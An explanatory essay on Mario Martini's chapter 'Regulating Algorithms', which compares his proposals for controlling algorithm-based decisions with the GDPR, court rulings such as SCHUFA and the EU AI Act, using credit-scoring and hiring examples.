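# Mario Martini's "Regulating Algorithms: How to Demystify the Alchemy of Code?"

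## The chapter, its German sources and the risks it addresses

*Regulating Algorithms: How to Demystify the Alchemy of Code?* is a book chapter in which the German public lawyer Mario Martini sets out how a legislature should regulate software that makes decisions about people. Cambridge University Press published it online on 4 July 2020. It is the third of ten chapters (pages 100–135) in *Algorithms and Law*, a collection by authors from Europe and the United States. In the abstract, Martini calls his proposals a "legislative blueprint". They proceed in chronological order, from rules that apply before anyone uses a system to remedies for people it has harmed.

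Martini defines an algorithm as a procedure that a programmer can put into code and a computer can complete in finite time. Such procedures help employers choose staff and universities allocate places, and they influence the terms on which people get credit. The software may decide alone, or it may produce a score or ranking before a person decides. Martini calls both "algorithm-based decision processes", and much of his argument depends on the fact that European data protection law treats them very differently.

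### The author and his readers

When the book came out, Martini held a chair of administrative science and of constitutional, administrative and European law at the German University of Administrative Sciences Speyer. He also led a programme on the state in the digital age at the German Research Institute for Public Administration. The contributors' notes in Ebers and Navas's *Algorithms and Law* also list him as a member of the German government's Data Ethics Commission. The commission had already published its final report, on 23 October 2019, according to *Recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission* (2019), a paper by the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv). Martini has since moved to the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, a German armed forces university, where he is professor of public law and digitization. The university's page *Univ.-Prof. Dr. jur. Mario Martini*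 dates the post from October 2024, though another page, *Prof. Dr. Mario Martini*, gives July.

The editors recommend the book to anyone interested in where computer science and law meet. This is a wider audience than the German lawyers and consumer advocates Martini addressed in his earlier texts. Many of the proposals in those texts would amend particular German statutes, but in 2017 he was already urging a single strategy for the European Union, partly because national parliaments have little freedom left to legislate on data protection.

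### From the German article to the English chapter

The ideas go back at least to Martini's *Algorithmen als Herausforderung für die Rechtsordnung* (2017) ("Algorithms as a challenge for the legal order"), an article in the law journal *JuristenZeitung*. It summarised interim findings from a project funded by the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection on the control of algorithms in the Internet of Things. In the article, Martini promised a book for 2018. It appeared in 2019 as *Blackbox Algorithmus*, a 400-page volume he wrote with the help of Michael Kolain and Jan Mysegades. One of its chapters arranges the building blocks of regulation "auf der Zeitachse" ("on the time axis").

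Martini then wrote an expert opinion for vzbv, *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse* ("Outlines of a control system for algorithm-based decision processes"), dated 1 May 2019. According to its first footnote, the opinion builds on the article and the book, especially in its part on regulatory instruments, and works them directly into the text.

The English chapter's first heading, "Algorithms As Key to a Digital Cognitive World", is nearly a translation of the first heading of the 2017 article. The second begins with "Out of Control?", the same English phrase that opens the 2019 opinion. The title's alchemy metaphor also appears in the conclusion of the 2017 article, where Martini wrote of the magic formulas of "algorithmic alchemy". The 2017 article and the 2020 chapter list the same three risks, in a different order, and the same four regulatory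 steps.

The arguments may differ even where the headings match, and Martini may have dropped or revised individual proposals in three years. The publisher provides only the chapter's abstract and contents list for free, so readers without the book have to take much of the reasoning from the German texts or from the English version of the opinion, which vzbv's *Artificial Intelligence & algorithmic systems* lists as *Fundamentals of a Regulatory System for Algorithm-based Processes*.

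### Three risks

The chapter first addresses opacity. Martini writes in the abstract that algorithms remain a partial "black box", a system whose route from input to result nobody can follow from outside. The 2019 opinion gives two causes, one technical and one legal. A neural network, which learns its own decision patterns from data, reaches its results through countless weighted steps, and Martini wrote in 2017 that even its makers can often say only that it reached a decision, not why. Where a company owns the software, trade secret law also regularly keeps outsiders from looking at the code.

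A remedy for the legal obstacle to understanding code may not help with the technical one, and vice versa. A court or an authority can overcome legal secrecy by inspecting the code in confidence. But the code of a neural network neither specifies nor shows the patterns the network has learned, so an inspector may learn little from reading it. Anyone may read open-source software, but few people have the skill to do so, and Martini concludes that ordinary consumers still need an expert body to check it.

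One of the opinion's examples shows how opacity affects people. An online platform's software detects that a customer is moving the mouse slowly and infers that the customer is dissatisfied, though the customer may simply be tired or have a slow computer. A customer who does not know about the inference can hardly dispute it. For Martini, the root of the problem is that only someone who knows and understands the data, the sequence of steps and the weight of each criterion can check whether a decision was lawful.

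The second risk is unlawful discrimination. Martini offers two reasons why software that looks objective may still treat people unfairly. One is that its designers build their own aims and assumptions into it, and those aims are more often commercial than public-spirited. The other is that such systems work by correlation, judging a person by what is probable for the group they assign that person to. The 2017 article gives the example of a credit applicant in Neukölln, a district of Berlin, who has to expect worse terms than someone of equal means in Charlottenburg, a few kilometres away. The lender is judging the applicant by the neighbours. Martini argues that if the system then uses its own results as input, it can entrench the inequality it started from.

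The practice in this example is more clearly unfair than illegal. The law forbids lenders to rely on characteristics such as sex or ethnic origin. A postcode is not one of these, so using it becomes legally suspect only where it stands in for one. To prove that it does, an applicant would need to know how the system weighs its data, so the first risk makes the second much harder to fight.

The third risk is that market power and knowledge become concentrated and influence political opinion. In 2017 Martini described this concentration as a spiral in which a company with a great deal of data predicts its customers' wishes well and so attracts more customers, who supply more data. In the worst case, newcomers can no longer enter the market and the company can steer public debate. His example is Facebook, which was suspected in 2016 of deliberately suppressing conservative news in its "Trending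 Topics" list and responded by publishing part of its internal selection rules.

This is the weakest of the three as Martini documents it. He speaks of rumours, and the charge was deliberate suppression, which concerns whoever controls the list and would stand even if the software did exactly what its owners wanted. Martini spends about a page on the subject, and none of the headings for his regulatory steps mentions competition or market power. More generally, he conceded in 2017 that fears of abuse were so far more common than actual violations of the law, and he warned legislators against letting fear alone guide them.

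### What the GDPR already covers

Martini builds on existing law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It forbids processing personal data unless one of a set of legal grounds permits it, requires whoever processes the data to inform the people concerned, and gives those people rights, such as the right to a copy of their data.

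Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. Martini sees behind this right the idea that software must not reduce human beings to mere objects of its decisions. The right has exceptions, notably where the person has consented or the decision is necessary for a contract. In those two cases, the organisation must take measures to protect the person's interests.

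The difficulty lies in the word "solely". If a bank's software rejects a loan applicant and no employee looks at the case, Article 22 applies. On Martini's reading, it also applies if an employee merely signs off the result, because the employee makes no real contribution. It does not apply if an employee judges the case by studying the score together with other documents, however much weight the score carried. The applicant, who sees only a letter of refusal, cannot tell which of these happened. vzbv's *Algorithmic Decision Making for the Benefit of Consumers* (2019) observes that with credit scores the bank employee's final decision is often only a formality.

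The restriction also limits the GDPR's special duty to disclose automated decision-making, which relies on the same definition as Article 22. Martini therefore finds what he calls a noticeable regulatory gap, because no effective regime covers software that only prepares or supports a human decision. In 2017 he placed credit scoring itself in this gap, reasoning that a score is not yet a decision. That reading is now partly out of date. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The judgment narrows the gap, but software that a human decision-maker consults as one source among several still falls into it.

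### Four steps along the time axis

Before turning to the four steps, the chapter discusses collective data protection. The 2017 article supports it with a partly economic argument for why users can't be relied on to protect themselves by reading the terms and refusing services they distrust. Reading pages of consent forms takes time, while the service is useful immediately, so users typically take the most convenient path even when they say they value their privacy. Martini does not think better information will solve this. He wants the law to treat data protection partly as a collective good, with public control to offset providers' advantage over users in knowledge and power.

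The control he proposes has four parts:

1. Preventive instruments apply before use. They include duties to inform, written assessments of possible harm and, for the most sensitive systems, permission from an authority.
2. Risk management by the operator and supervision by public authorities accompany the system while it runs.
3. Protection after the event consists of liability rules and easier access to the courts.
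4. Under an Algorithmic Responsibility Code, firms publicly declare whether they follow a set of rules of good practice.

The case for spreading regulation over time is that software changes. A system that an authority has approved may behave differently a few months later, after an update or because it has kept learning, so an initial check is not enough. Lawsuits can come too late. Martini points out that a judgment that becomes final two years after the discriminatory decision may concern a system that no longer exists in that form. The chapter devotes about thirteen pages to prevention, more than to the other three steps together.

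The fourth step, a code of conduct, fits the scheme less well because it does not belong to any particular moment. In 2017 Martini put it third, as self-regulation that runs alongside the use of the software, before protection after harm, but in the chapter he puts it last. The move probably matters little in substance, but it suggests that the time axis is a way of ordering the instruments rather than a full procedure that every system goes through.

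Martini proposes many instruments because algorithm-based decision processes differ too much from one sector to the next for a single rule. He grants in the 2019 opinion that a "one size fits all" rule would be attractive because it would be comparatively easy to put into practice. He argues that the legislature should match each duty to the danger that a given use presents, and should keep the burden on small firms and non-profit associations to what is necessary. In a footnote, he explains that he is offering a construction kit from which the legislature takes what suits the case, and does not want every instrument in force at once.

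This flexibility requires someone to decide which systems are dangerous enough for which duties, and a firm needs to know the answer before it invests. In the 2017 article, Martini left the question largely open, noting that the legislature would have to define the sensitive fields and the threshold precisely. In the 2019 opinion, he devotes more than twenty-five pages to possible thresholds, among them a firm's turnover, the number of people affected and the importance of the fundamental rights at stake, and then considers how to combine them. vzbv reduced the matter to two questions, first whether a system is relevant enough to regulate at all and then which instruments fit it.

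## Before use: information duties, impact assessments and approval

Pages 112 to 125 of the chapter cover what a legislature can require before anyone uses a system. Every requirement costs the operator money. Martini notes in the 2019 opinion that this cost can make networked or learning software unprofitable. A regulator therefore first has to decide which systems need rules.

### Deciding which systems need rules

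The simplest threshold is numerical. Under the GDPR, for example, firms with fewer than 250 employees generally need not keep a record of their data processing. Martini considers headcount a poor measure because it shows how many jobs would be lost if a firm closed, but not how much data the firm handles or how sensitive the data are. Turnover, which competition authorities use to decide which mergers to examine, at least shows how widely a product has spread. But a firm can threaten privacy on a large scale without billions in turnover, and Martini cites Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data for political campaigns. He would use turnover mainly to exempt small firms from duties that might stifle them.

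The number of people affected is a closer but still imperfect measure of the danger. France uses such a measure when it applies stricter rules to online platforms with more than five million visitors a month. But millions of people can use a calculator app without any risk to their rights, while just 80 robots that transport chemicals may be very dangerous.

Martini therefore prefers to ask how seriously a use interferes with fundamental rights such as equality, health and control over one's own data. One sign of serious interference is that a system can exclude people from an important part of life and leave them no equivalent alternative. He takes this test from a German Federal Constitutional Court decision on football stadium bans. The large credit agencies meet it because someone with a bad score from SCHUFA, the best-known German agency, will struggle to open a bank account, rent a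 flat or get a mobile phone contract, even if the agency has confused them with a person of the same name.

This criterion is vague, as Martini concedes, so neither firms nor authorities can reliably predict from it whether a duty applies. He proposes combining a list of sensitive sectors with an overall assessment of risk, which he defines as the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. A public body would first rate typical uses, such as credit scoring, as high, considerable or low in sensitivity. An operator could then get a lower rating, for example by anonymising data, if the supervisory authority confirmed it. Firms that rated themselves too low, deliberately or through gross negligence, would face penalties. However, he gives no scale for probability or severity, so the formula does little to show whether a duty applies until someone has written the lists.

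The AI Act, the European Union's Regulation 2024/1689 on artificial intelligence, also relies on lists. It bans a few practices, imposes most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, requires disclosure for certain others such as chatbots, and places few requirements on the rest. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs testing by an outside body. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, education and the scoring of people's creditworthiness.

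A system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, a law firm's edition of the original text. A credit score is a profile, so a credit scoring system stays high-risk even when a bank employee is involved. Without this rule, the exemption could have reopened the gap that worried Martini, who wanted to bring software that prepares human decisions under control.

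The AI Act's resemblance to Martini's scheme does not prove that he influenced it. He borrowed from medicines law, which sorts drugs into free sale, pharmacy-only and prescription, while the Act builds on European product safety law. The two also differ in scope. The abstract of *Regulating Algorithms* addresses the risks of both rule-based and learning systems, whereas the Act excludes software that only executes rules written by people. A simple points table for loans might therefore fall within Martini's proposals but outside the Act.

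Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed them. According to the National Law Review, a legal news site, the duties for Annex III systems, including credit assessment, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for systems built into regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. Firms also still lack final guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The European Commission was due to issue guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but they were still a draft when the law firm Paul, Weiss described them in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* after the July amendments.

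### A loan refused on a score

Suppose a bank obtains an applicant's low score from a credit agency and an employee signs the refusal without checking anything else. On Martini's reading, Article 22 still applies, so the bank must tell the applicant about the automated decision and the logic behind it, and the applicant can ask for human review. If the employee also weighs the applicant's payslips, the decision is no longer based "solely" on software and these rights no longer apply. An applicant who receives no notice may reasonably but wrongly conclude that no automated decision took place.

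The division of labour between bank and agency made this problem worse. If a score is not a decision, as Martini held in 2017, these rules do not require the agency to explain the logic behind it. The bank does make a decision, but it often does not know how the agency calculated the score.

In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain the score. The agency disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a score is itself a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the applicant could not get the information from the agency and the bank would not have it.

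| What the bank's employee does | GDPR on Martini's 2019 reading | GDPR since the SCHUFA judgment | Martini's proposed extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs without checking | Article 22 applies to the bank's decision | Article 22 also applies to the agency's score | Information and reasons due |
| Checks other papers but relies heavily on the score | Article 22 does not apply | Article 22 applies to the agency's score | Information and reasons due |
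| Treats the score as one minor factor | Article 22 does not apply | Article 22 does not apply | Information and reasons due if the use counts as sensitive |

Martini would extend the duty to inform by making it depend instead on how sensitive the use is. He gives lending based on a score as an example. A bank could not avoid the duty by adding an employee to the process, and the applicant would not have to find out what the employee did.

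Martini does not want to widen Article 22 itself, though. He finds it tempting for consumers to extend the article to decisions resting "predominantly or solely" on automated processing, but rejects this as too crude because a general ban on profiling would go too far. The applicant in the second and third rows would therefore learn more about the refusal but gain no right under Article 22 to have a person reconsider it.

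### Labels and general information

People can challenge the use of software only if they know about it, so Martini begins with a duty to label it. Articles 13 and 14 GDPR already require firms to disclose when they make solely automated decisions and, at least where profiling is involved, to provide meaningful information about the logic, significance and intended effects of those decisions. Martini drafted a clause for both articles that would extend these duties to every application that is sensitive for fundamental rights. He considers this especially necessary where people have no choice about the analysis, as with Austria's plan to score unemployed people before deciding on job support.

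Martini warned in 2017 that a written label might only add another unread paragraph to the privacy notice. He wants firms to use symbols that people can grasp at a glance. The GDPR permits standard icons but doesn't require them. In 2019 he also suggested a traffic-light rating like the energy labels on household appliances. Such a rating may not help loan applicants much. If every lender's form carries the same red light, applicants learn that scoring is sensitive but can't use the rating to choose between lenders.

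The transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt. They mostly concern chatbots and AI-generated content. Article 26(11) is closer to Martini's proposal. It requires those who use Annex III systems to inform people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them. It therefore covers partly automated decisions, which fall outside the GDPR's rules on decisions based "solely" on automated processing. But this duty is one of the high-risk rules, so it will not help loan applicants before December 2027.

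In 2017, Martini proposed more extensive duties for services that select news automatically, such as Google News. Those above a certain size would have to show the public how they choose and rank reports, and disclose business ties that give them a reason to favour some content. He rejected a duty to present a balanced range of opinion, because people use these services to get a selection that suits them.

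### Reasons for the individual decision

In 2019 Martini found no general duty in the GDPR to explain individual results, such as why a bank refused a particular loan. A description of how the bank scores its customers would not give the applicant that reason. One of the GDPR's recitals, which precede its articles and are not binding, mentions an explanation of the decision reached. Martini read this as applying only to people who had already put their own view to the firm.

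Martini proposes a duty to give reasons for automated decisions and for decisions people make with the help of software. In 2017 he called such an explanation a "digital package leaflet", after the information sheet in a box of medicine. It would explain in simple language the comparison groups, criteria and principles behind the result, with more detail where the risk of discrimination is greater. Programmers may find this very hard to provide for a neural network, but he argues that technical difficulty does not necessarily make it legally impossible.

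The proposed duty to give reasons departs from a basic principle of private law, under which a bank or a landlord can normally refuse a contract without saying why. Even German anti-discrimination law does not strictly oblige private parties to give reasons. Martini justifies the exception by arguing that software, because it works by correlation, sometimes makes mistakes that would surprise a human decision-maker. He would therefore confine the duty to sensitive decisions where this risk is real. The argument is only partly convincing, because human lenders also judge people by type, and an applicant turned down by a prejudiced clerk needs a reason just as much.

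Trade secrets set a second limit. Martini would not require a firm to publish its source code or reveal personal data about others in the comparison group. He thinks the person affected needs to know the basic structure of the decision, and that examining the code itself should be left to confidential inspection.

The Court of Justice has since taken a similar position on secrecy, but it interpreted existing law more broadly than Martini had. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the right of access in Article 15 GDPR includes an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula is not enough, because the customer could not understand it. It may be enough to show how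 far different personal data would have changed the result, for instance whether a longer period at the same address would have raised the score. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the customer's interest in access against the firm's interest in secrecy case by case. National law may not automatically exclude access whenever a business secret is at stake.

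This also partly answers the objection that laypeople cannot use explanations. They can use one that lists the facts that counted against them, though they cannot learn from it whether the lender was right to count those facts.

Unlike the judgment, Article 86 of the AI Act does not depend on a solely automated decision. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide to the consolidated text, summarises it as a right to explanations of individual decisions based on Annex III systems. Under the 2024 wording, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank would have to explain what part the score played and the main elements of its decision. The applicant might still have to ask the agency, under the GDPR, why the score was low. Because the right applies only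 to high-risk systems, it is doubtful whether anyone can use it before that classification takes effect in December 2027.

### Access to data and inferences

An applicant may suspect that the bank or the agency has got a fact wrong. The GDPR right to a copy of one's data applies whether or not a decision is automated, so the applicant can check for an outdated debt or a wrong address. Martini reads this right as covering mainly the data fed into the system. On his reading, it does not fully extend to the output, such as the label "emotionally stable" or a 70 per cent probability that someone is gay. That reading was already open to dispute, because the Court of Justice had held in its Nowak judgment of December 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam paper were the candidate's personal data, even though they were opinions.

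The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed letting people contest inferences that are unverifiable or prone to error. A firm would have to explain why it needed the data, why the inference mattered to the decision and whether its methods were reliable. Martini sees the appeal but decides against an enforceable right to reasonable inferences. He argues that nobody has a right to be seen by others in a particular way, and that a court cannot verify a value judgment. He also thinks that customers who argue with a company about their profile will achieve little. He would rather have an authority check the model's assumptions, which would protect everyone the model affects.

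This is probably the better remedy for systematic errors, because an authority can compare thousands of results while an individual sees only one. It does less for someone a generally sound model is wrong about. For example, slow mouse movements may be a sign of dissatisfaction in most people, but a particular customer may move the mouse slowly because they are tired.

### Published impact assessments

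Individual rights help only the people who use them, whereas an impact assessment requires the operator to look for harm in advance. Article 35 GDPR already requires one where data processing is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Martini finds its scope oddly narrow because a risk to health or property can help trigger the duty, but the operator then has to assess only the consequences for the protection of personal data. The operator of a care robot would not have to assess the most important danger, that the robot might drop a patient.

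Martini would widen the impact assessment to cover all the interests at risk and require operators of sensitive systems to publish it. A public register could collect the results, except for anything legitimately secret, as registers already do for the risk analyses of medicines. People could then decide for themselves whether to use a service, and researchers and consumer bodies could compare operators.

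Publishing impact assessments is a burden for small firms. Martini considers requiring it only in cases so risky that the GDPR already obliges the operator to consult the supervisory authority. He decides against this because people should be able to learn about a service's risks before it dominates the market. He would instead drop the duty to publish a full assessment where a system hardly affects fundamental rights. A firm's size would matter less than how it uses the software. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act do take size into account. In its introduction to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, notes that they simplify documentation duties for small and medium-sized enterprises and somewhat larger "small mid-caps".

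Article 27 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires an assessment of the broader kind. Before first use, the organisation must describe how it will use the system, whom this may affect, what harm could follow, how people will oversee the system and what it will do if something goes wrong. The duty applies to public bodies, to private providers of public services, and to those who use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. It generally does not apply to a private employer that uses software to sort job applications, even though recruitment, like credit scoring, is on the Annex III list.

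The Act also requires less publication than Martini proposes. The bank reports the results of its assessment to the market surveillance authority, and only public authorities must enter a summary in an EU database. The loan applicant would have no general right to read the bank's assessment.

### Prior approval

A published assessment may reveal a danger without preventing anyone from using the system. Requiring approval before use would prevent this, but Martini writes in the 2019 opinion that compulsory approval involves considerable bureaucracy, can slow economic activity and usually goes too far. He sees a case for it in three fields: public administration, where software may help allocate university places, welfare benefits or subsidies; uses that could seriously harm fundamental rights, above all health; and uses that could affect elections or the formation of public opinion.

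In 2017 Martini had taken a firmer line on the state, writing that approval should in principle be mandatory for all software used by authorities. For private operators, he wanted it only in especially sensitive areas or where serious damage threatened. He called the procedure an "Algorithmen-TÜV", after the German inspection bodies best known for testing cars. Inspectors would examine the code of conventional programs and check whether the programs use their data correctly. For learning systems, they would also check that the training met fixed standards.

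It is unclear whether a credit score would need approval. Martini places credit agencies among the sectors that deserve a stricter regime but does not mention them when he discusses approval. A table of examples at the end of the opinion provides for approval of care robots and self-driving cars, but not of software that selects job applicants. He describes the table's ratings as provisional.

The AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a high-risk system goes on the market, but for most of the uses listed in Annex III, no authority has to give permission in advance. Under Article 43, the provider of a credit-scoring system, for example, checks its own product against the legal requirements. Outside bodies are involved mainly for certain biometric systems and for products that already need independent testing, such as many medical devices.

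Approval also covers only the system as it was when it was checked, so Martini adds continuous controls. He does not say how much a system may change before it needs a new permit. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes in a learning system that the provider planned and documented at the start. This exemption makes learning systems workable, but the more broadly a provider describes the changes it expects, the more it can make without a new assessment.

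### Proof that the statistics are valid

Public inspectors and providers both need a standard for checking a scoring system. Martini wants operators to prove a statistically valid connection between the data they use and the result they seek. German law had already required a scientifically recognised method for scoring, but had not specified what counts as valid. He would have the legislature or government specify this, and would extend the requirement to all profiling, including by social networks. The requirements would be stricter for more important decisions. A good model's results should also come with a measure of their uncertainty, so that a bank employee could see whether a score was well supported or close to a guess.

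Martini wants the rule in the GDPR itself. The GDPR's recitals already call for appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, but they are not binding. He considered the German scoring provision incompatible with EU law because the GDPR left no room for it. In the SCHUFA case, the referring German court also seriously doubted that the provision was compatible, and the Court of Justice left that question for the German court to examine. The AI Act has no general test of statistical validity for profiling, but it requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and their training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative.

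Martini's standard also requires a criterion to be legally permissible, because validity alone would not protect the applicant from Neukölln. If people in a district do default more often, a postcode is a valid predictor, and the lender can prove it. Protection against unfair scoring therefore depends mostly on the legal requirement. Statistics cannot determine what is permissible, so someone has to decide whether a lender may hold the neighbours' debts against an applicant who has always paid.

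## During and after use: supervision, liability and the responsibility code

According to the contents list in Ebers and Navas, the chapter has about three pages on controls for software in use, under the heading "Accompanying Risk Management and Supervision by Public Authorities". The 2019 opinion has about fourteen pages on these controls and includes the full reasoning.

### The operator's duties

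In the opinion, Martini borrows from German pollution control law, under which the operator of a plant must keep it within the rules for as long as it runs. Anyone who uses learning software in a sensitive field would likewise have to test its results before use and keep checking them afterwards. These checks would cover only whether the results are lawful. Martini leaves out wider social and economic effects because assessing them would soon make the task unmanageable.

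Discrimination is the main thing to look for. In one of Martini's examples, software that rates employees learns that hours worked are a good sign of "excellent" performance. It then puts women at a disadvantage, because far more women than men work part-time to look after their families. Lawyers call this indirect discrimination, because the criterion looks neutral and nobody programmed the software to consider sex. Martini would require operators to choose and check their training data with this danger in mind, and he suggests standard data sets as one way to do this.

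Germany's General Equal Treatment Act already forbids such discrimination in employment, but it covers only some areas of life. Martini considers extending it to all unequal treatment that results from algorithmic data analysis. He hesitates because the Act has a long history of abusive compensation claims. A more cautious legislature could add only specific fields, such as consumer contracts based on a score, or specific techniques, such as facial recognition.

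Operators of sensitive systems would also have to run a risk management system, which the GDPR does not require. They would check which of the dangers expected in the impact assessment have become real and respond to them, for instance by having a person review decisions when there are signs of an error. Operators above a certain size would appoint a risk manager trained in statistics, mathematics and computer science. Like an actuary in an insurance company, this person would look for errors, report them internally and press for corrections. Martini adds that the risk manager might be personally liable. This would be a good reason to insist on corrections, but it could also deter qualified people from taking the job.

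Article 9 of the AI Act requires risk management throughout the life of a high-risk system. It places this duty on the provider, usually the company that developed the software, while Martini places it on the operator. For hiring software, responsibility therefore falls first on the vendor under the Act and on the employer under Martini's proposal. Article 72 narrows the difference by making the vendor collect data on how the system performs after sale, and employers have their own duty to monitor it. These duties under the Act apply to hiring tools only from December 2027.

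The code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which accompanies the AI Act, divides the risk manager's work among several people. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers should allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This separates the people who manage a risk from those who check their work, which is impossible with a single risk manager.

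### A constructed hiring example

Suppose a hiring tool accepts 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 42 of 100 from group B. A control algorithm, which Martini describes as software that searches another system's results for anomalies, would flag the gap. Group B's acceptance rate is 18 percentage points lower, or 70 per cent of group A's. If both groups had the same chance of acceptance, a gap this wide would occur by luck only once or twice in a hundred trials. Under a US rule of thumb from 1978, any rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's is a warning sign, but EU law sets no fixed percentage.

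The gap alone does not prove unlawful discrimination. Suppose the tool favours applicants who meet a criterion, and 50 people in group A meet it but only 20 in group B.

| Applicants | Group A accepted | Group B accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the criterion | 45 of 50 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Do not meet it | 15 of 50 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All | 60 of 100 (60%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

The tool treats both groups the same when applicants are alike on this point, so the whole gap comes from the criterion. If the criterion is experience with the machines the new employee will operate, the employer can probably justify it. If it is an unbroken record of full-time work and group B consists of women, the case resembles Martini's example of the staff ratings, and the employer will find it much harder to show that the criterion is necessary. The figures are identical in both cases, so no statistical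 test can tell them apart.

Logs help an inspector find out which case it is. A control algorithm mostly works backwards from results. As Martini explained in 2017, it uses the same statistical methods as the system it examines to find which factors count most. Good logs record the program version, the data and the criteria behind each decision. With them, an inspector could fill in all but the bottom row of the table and see whether the tool had used the criterion from the start or only since an update. The inspector would still have to ask the employer why the job requires it.

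Martini conceded in the same article that full logging of networked or learning systems can be extremely expensive. His 2019 opinion offers the alternative of letting operators decide how much to log in all but the most sensitive uses. But if a claimant pointed to signs of unlawful processing and the logs were missing or inadequate, the operator would have to prove that the processing had been lawful. Firms would then log most where they expected expensive lawsuits. This incentive is weak where people rarely sue, and rejected applicants are unlikely to sue if they don't know that software sorted them.

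Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic logging in high-risk systems, and firms must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The logs must help trace risks and monitor how the systems operate. The article does not expressly require a record of how much each factor counted for a particular applicant, so logs that satisfy it may not settle a dispute like this one.

Any comparison of groups is also difficult in practice, because the operator has to know who belongs to which group and the GDPR restricts the use of data on characteristics such as ethnic origin. The AI Act created an exception for detecting and correcting bias. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July 2026 amendments extend the legal basis for such processing.

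### Access for inspectors

Martini wants operators of sensitive systems to maintain a technical interface through which the authority can test the version actually in use at any time, since an inspection is of little use if the operator shows it an old version. The authority could also examine the source code, the learning mechanism, the underlying data and the results, with confidential procedures to protect trade secrets. He sees a particular need for this in credit scoring. OpenSCHUFA, a campaign that collected data from volunteers to investigate SCHUFA's scores from outside, soon reached its limits because it had too little data and the data were not varied enough.

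Consumer associations would like to use the same interface, but Martini decides against it. Thorough tests by private bodies could expose trade secrets and, in extreme cases, impair the system's stability. A single odd result may also be what he calls a phantom rather than a real fault. He proposes instead that authorised associations should be able to compel the authority to run a test if they present signs of an unlawful practice and show that they could not otherwise make proper use of their right to sue.

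This protects trade secrets, but it leaves associations with a problem of evidence. An association that had heard only from a few disappointed applicants might not get the test that would produce the figures of 60 and 42, even though those figures would easily justify the test. Whether associations can obtain tests therefore depends largely on how much initial evidence the legislature requires.

Article 74 of the AI Act gives authorities access to a high-risk system's documentation and training data, remotely where appropriate. They can see the source code only if they make a reasoned request and other checks have proved insufficient. Anyone may complain to the authority about a breach of the Act, but the authority does not have to run a test in response.

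### One regulator or a support unit

In Germany, responsibility for software is split among the competition authority, the media authorities of the federal states, financial and stock exchange supervisors, the anti-discrimination agency and the data protection authorities. Martini sees the appeal of a single agency, which could bring scarce technical experts together but would still need specialists in each area of law. The German constitution also leaves most enforcement to the states, and EU law requires independent data protection authorities, so Germany could not simply merge these authorities into a new body.

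Martini recommends a federal support unit that would examine software for the existing authorities and help turn legal requirements into technical standards. The authorities would keep the power to decide. His models include the Federal Office for Information Security. He also considers a private company, which might find it easier to recruit good staff but would need strict legal safeguards because it would handle the trade secrets of the firms it examined. The vzbv likewise calls for a support unit and for interfaces through which authorities can inspect systems.

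However, a support unit cannot make up for an agency's lack of powers. In the hiring example, the unit could run the control algorithm and analyse the logs, but Germany's anti-discrimination agency mainly advises people and seeks settlements. It cannot order a private employer to stop using a tool. The unit would have to be accompanied by the powers of inspection and enforcement that Martini proposes elsewhere in the opinion.

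The AI Act also lets member states divide supervision among several authorities, and it generally assigns banks' high-risk systems to financial supervisors. Supervision is now more centralised at the European level because, as Orrick notes, the 2026 amendments expand the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office.

### Who has to prove what

Someone who sues for damages normally has to prove that the defendant broke a duty, was at fault and thereby caused the harm. A person who cannot see how the software works can hardly prove any of this. Martini compares this with medical and product liability, where German law already makes proof easier for the injured person.

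Under Martini's proposal, the claimant would only need to present facts, such as a test result, that make it more likely than not that an impermissible criterion entered the decision. To avoid liability, the operator would then have to produce its logs, prove that it had supervised the system adequately, or undermine the presumption in some other way.

German equal treatment law already eases the burden of proof in a similar way, so this would change less for job applicants than for people in fields the law does not cover. Applicants have more trouble getting the initial facts to support a claim. In its Meister judgment of 2012 (C-415/10), the Court of Justice held that EU law gives a rejected applicant no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to give any information can count as evidence.

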